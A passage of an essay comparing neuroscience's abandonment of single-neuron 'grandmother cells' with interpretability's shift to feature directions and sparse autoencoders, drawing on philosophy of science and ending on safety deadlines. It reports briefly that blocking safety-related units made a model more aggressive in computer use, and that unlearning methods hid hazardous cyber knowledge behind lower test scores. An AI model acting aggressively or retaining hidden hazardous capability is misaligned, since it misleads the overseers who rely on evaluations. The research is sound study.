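All the transistors share the six signals, s, but each has its own weights, w, and none of these numbers can be negative. Jonas and Kording compared the six signals with 25 known signals in the chip. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and the memory signal are real parts of how the chip works, but you can't tell from them that it decodes instructions or keeps numbers in registers.

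There are good arguments in defence of neuroscience. Brains differ from chips, and Jonas and Kording themselves advise caution in generalising from one to the other. They also studied only the start of each game, and admit they would have learned more by making the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. Good experiments on brains are more targeted. For example, Sadtler and his colleagues tested a specific prediction by changing the rule for the cursor.

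The second premise is therefore true of prediction and partly true of explanation. Finding a meaningful signal in a population's activity only begins to explain it. The same caution applies to SAEs, which also rebuild activity from a weighted sum of learned parts. Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems that people already understand, and interpretability researchers now do so. The networks in *InterpBench* (2024) carry out a known algorithm, but their weights and activations resemble those of normally trained networks. Researchers can use them to check whether a method finds the right mechanism.

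### Is interpretability's change of the same kind?

Researchers in both fields moved from single units to patterns across many units, although interpretability researchers mostly still wanted a list of labelled parts. A newer objection is that interpretability researchers had less to correct than they thought. Cammarata blames much of the early confusion on design faults in one image network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) retested three common reasons for giving up on neurons in language models: neurons respond to unrelated things, the meaning of activity seems to change from layer to layer, and a single fact seems to involve many neurons.

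Researchers looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at its inputs might conclude that it mixes computer security with the Bible. But in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", which is a simpler explanation.

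In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Superposition might also be common in one part of a network and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the running total passed between layers, where there is more need for compression. She does not expect it in the MLP neurons, because interference would cause too much noise.

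Model size may matter too. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep active on each piece of text for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Tigges and colleagues had found that rise after silencing most of the neurons in one model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twenty-fold. Even if each neuron in a large model is easy to understand, a full explanation of one prediction may involve very many neurons.

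The best reply to these objections is that nobody is returning to labelling a neuron only by the inputs that excite it most. Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap also study what a neuron's output does and how neurons work together, much as neuroscientists now study a cell as part of a population. But this reply changes the third premise. The two fields are most alike in that researchers began testing labels instead of trusting them, and less alike in what they now use in place of the neuron.

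### Barwich on ideas that fade

Barwich, a philosopher and historian of science, argues that it is useful to treat the grandmother cell as a failure even though nobody refuted it. She thinks many ideas fail this way, as researchers gradually abandon them for others that explain more.

In her account, the term caught on because it worked as a placeholder. It connected evidence that neurons respond selectively, that specialised neurons cluster in certain areas, and that signals become more specialised at each stage of processing. Many scientific terms begin as placeholders, and the good ones become more precise as experimenters discover the mechanism behind them, as happened with cell-surface receptors. Neuroscientists never made "grandmother cell" precise. They did not settle whether the cell would respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether it would respond to the smell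 of her house as well as to her face.

Barwich thinks the term "grandmother cell" did most harm by hiding other explanations. It suggested that specialised cells come at the end of a chain that builds complex objects from simple parts. But the cell that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow may have linked two people whom the patient had learned to associate. Someone who calls it a grandmother cell is less likely to ask how such associations form. Barwich also argues that the focus on objects drew attention away from how the brain represents their background.

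Barwich recommends what she calls failure analysis. Researchers treat an idea as a failure, ask which assumptions made it attractive, and look for alternatives that those assumptions had hidden. This doesn't prove the idea wrong, and she accepts that someone may yet discover a grandmother cell. But the method has no clear rule for when to begin, so researchers could apply it too early to a good idea that temporarily lacked support. In the late 1970s, for instance, face cells might have looked like a failure because other laboratories had not yet replicated them.

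One warning sign, according to Barwich, is that an idea's defenders keep changing its definition to fit new observations. She accuses Roy of doing this with grandmother cells. Stretching a definition to cover any result preserves the term but makes it less and less informative about the brain.

### Have researchers redefined "feature" too often?

"Feature" has had several meanings within a few years. In 2020, Olah and colleagues used it for a direction. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Many researchers then used the word for the units of SAEs, and some now also count circles and curves as features.

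*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out another ambiguity. Researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the direction the vehicle and the bridge the content. This distinction makes some disagreements clearer. If two SAEs find different directions, their results differ about the vehicle, but both may still show that the model represents the bridge.

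Changing a definition can be a legitimate correction if the new definition can also be tested and fail. Researchers who moved from neurons to directions could have found that no directions were clearer than neurons. If SAE units were a model's features, repeated training should have found the same units, and often it did not. Researchers published those failures, and many lowered their hopes for SAEs. Barwich's warning would apply if they had instead responded that every set of units is another valid way to divide the model.

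Williams and colleagues come close to saying this, but they have a good reason. They doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. If networks are similar, researchers need not worry just because a larger SAE splits a broad unit into narrow ones. So that this view can't be used to excuse any result, Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. A set of units that adds nothing to what simpler methods offer would fail this test.

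Researchers could also state in advance what they mean by saying that a unit represents something. Pohl and colleagues give formulas for two of their criteria:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Here s is the feature, r is the response, H is the uncertainty about each in bits, and I is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Suppose that half of all texts mention a bridge, and that a unit has four equally common levels of activity, two that occur only when the text mentions a bridge and two that occur only when it doesn't. The level is always enough to tell whether the text mentions a bridge, so I and H(s) are both 1 bit and the sensitivity is 1. But H(r) is 2 bits, so the specificity is only ½, and half of the information in the unit's activity is about something else. A researcher who calls it a "bridge feature" would have to say whether that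 specificity is good enough.

Neuroscientists have the same trouble with the word. Vaccari and colleagues note that a neuron tuned to location and context counts as mixed, while one tuned only to location usually counts as selective, even though a location has two coordinates.

### Three philosophers on false and abandoned ideas

William Wimsatt argued in a 1987 essay, *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, that a false model can help researchers find a better one, especially if they can work out where it goes wrong. For instance, they can use it as a baseline and study how the data differ from it. Neuroscientists have used the model of purely selective neurons this way. Rigotti and colleagues could tell that 24 dimensions was a lot because simulated purely selective neurons gave fewer than eight.

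Hasok Chang describes a similar process in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Then they used thermometers to correct touch. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but a thermometer gives a single reading. People later used newer instruments to correct the early thermometers. On this view, it was reasonable for interpretability researchers to start with neurons they could label, as long as they could correct the labels with later tools.

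Chang also sees value in continuing to work with old ideas. Barwich cites his argument that chemists gave up too soon on phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. The concept pointed to observations that scientists later connected with electrochemistry, so keeping it alongside oxygen might have led to the electrochemical discoveries sooner. By the same reasoning, interpretability benefits from researchers who still study neurons.

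Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) gives more reason for caution. It lists theories that succeeded even though their central entities do not exist. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light was a wave in an invisible substance called the ether, and their theory correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. Physicists later abandoned the ether. Similarly, feature directions could support good predictions without being the parts a network actually uses. But Laudan had argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that a field progresses by solving more problems, whether or not its theories are true. By that measure, feature directions could strengthen interpretability even if researchers later replace them.

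### Four tests of a correction

These arguments suggest four signs that a correction has strengthened a field:

1. The old results survive as special cases.
2. The new account explains the old mistake.
3. It leads to new predictions that could fail, and some of them succeed.
4. The new unit does not depend on a single method.

In both fields, the revised concept easily accounts for the old results. A linear readout can give one neuron a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, so a tuned neuron is a special case of a population code. Similarly, a single artificial neuron is one direction in activation space. But this would be true of any neuron, so it is a weak test. A better account would predict where clearly interpretable neurons occur. Dravid and colleagues attempt this by proposing that the most useful features get their own neurons. Vaccari and colleagues regard the Jennifer Aniston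 neuron as a rare extreme among neurons with mixed responses, but this doesn't explain why the medial temporal lobe has so many like it.

Vaccari and colleagues say that many earlier studies tested only a few variables and presented rare, purely selective neurons as typical. Interpretability researchers similarly relied on the inputs that excited a neuron most. Researchers in both fields can therefore explain how their methods misled them, though interpretability researchers still disagree about why networks have polysemantic neurons. Vaccari and colleagues also warn that an apparently selective neuron may be a mixed one that nobody has tested enough. The warning is reasonable, but someone could use it to dismiss every selective neuron, and then no recording could count against mixed selectivity.

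Neuroscientists have the better record of new predictions, such as that monkeys would have difficulty producing unfamiliar patterns of neural activity. Interpretability researchers had an early success when they looked for sparse directions in language models and found some that were clearer than neurons. They also hoped that SAEs would find stable units and make better detectors than simple probes, but this mostly didn't happen.

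Interventions have also had unexpected effects. In *The Story So Far* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how Anthropic tried to make a model called Mythos less aggressive in its use of computers. Researchers blocked SAE units that represented security risks and unsafe code, but the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those units to recognise what it should not do. The researchers could not predict the effect of blocking the units from their labels, even though the labels were accurate.

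*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that researchers should compare explanations by simplicity as well as accuracy, and look for laws that unify separate findings. An SAE with 34 million units may rebuild a model's activity more accurately than one with a million, but the gain in accuracy has to be large enough to justify 33 million extra units.

A revised concept is more credible if it doesn't depend on one method. Neuroscientists find population structure with electrodes, brain scans and interventions, although their estimates of its dimensionality depend on the task and the measure. Feature directions also meet this standard fairly well, because linear probes, simple averages and SAEs can all find useful ones. Individual SAE units meet it poorly, because retraining the SAE with a different random seed can replace many of them.

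*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* suggests looking for what stays the same when such details change. In some networks, the algorithm stays fairly constant during training and across model sizes, even when different components carry it out. If this is common, algorithms may be a more stable unit than neurons or features.

### One case, a short history and a deadline

Even a close match between the two fields would not prove much. Neuroscience is a single case, and people who choose it for comparison already know that it survived. Suppose that 90 per cent of thriving fields revise a founding concept, but so do 80 per cent of failing ones. Someone who had given interpretability even odds of thriving should, after the revision, raise the probability only slightly:

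0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 per cent

If 70 per cent of thriving fields and 20 per cent of failing ones would pass some stricter test, passing it would raise the probability that a field is thriving from 50 to 78 per cent. I made up these figures for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

The outcome in neuroscience is not final either. Pohl and colleagues say that the field still has no unified framework for representation and that neuroscientists report being very unsure which findings count as evidence for it.

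The revision also happened much faster in interpretability. Neuroscience took more than 50 years to get from Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings to the 2013 analysis of mixed selectivity. Interpretability researchers went from the sentiment neuron to serious doubts about SAEs in less than ten years. They can work faster because they can copy a network and alter any part of it. But while neuroscientists can expect a cat's visual cortex to work much as it did in 1958, AI developers keep replacing their networks, so a finding about a model from 2023 may not apply to its successors.

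Interpretability research for AI safety also has a deadline, because people need assurance about a system before they rely on it. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of investment have produced almost no returns. They cite, for example, a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to perform a particular task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone can explain terabytes of weights simply enough for people to grasp without leaving out the rare cases that matter most for safety.

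Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more hopeful in an essay published a month earlier. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he thought researchers could achieve an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They therefore accept the shift from single neurons to populations but reject the goal of tracing every mechanism. In reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism, Williams and colleagues argue that a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones, and that the smaller parts are not necessarily more important.

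Rare cases are a harder problem, because an explanation that covers 99 per cent of a model's behaviour could be an excellent scientific result and still miss the behaviour that makes the model dangerous. Interpretability could therefore become a stronger science without being ready in time. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now prioritises nearer goals, for which a partial understanding may be enough.

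Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested what such an understanding can do. The neurons they chose detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. A safety team that looked only at the models' lower test scores could have missed this.
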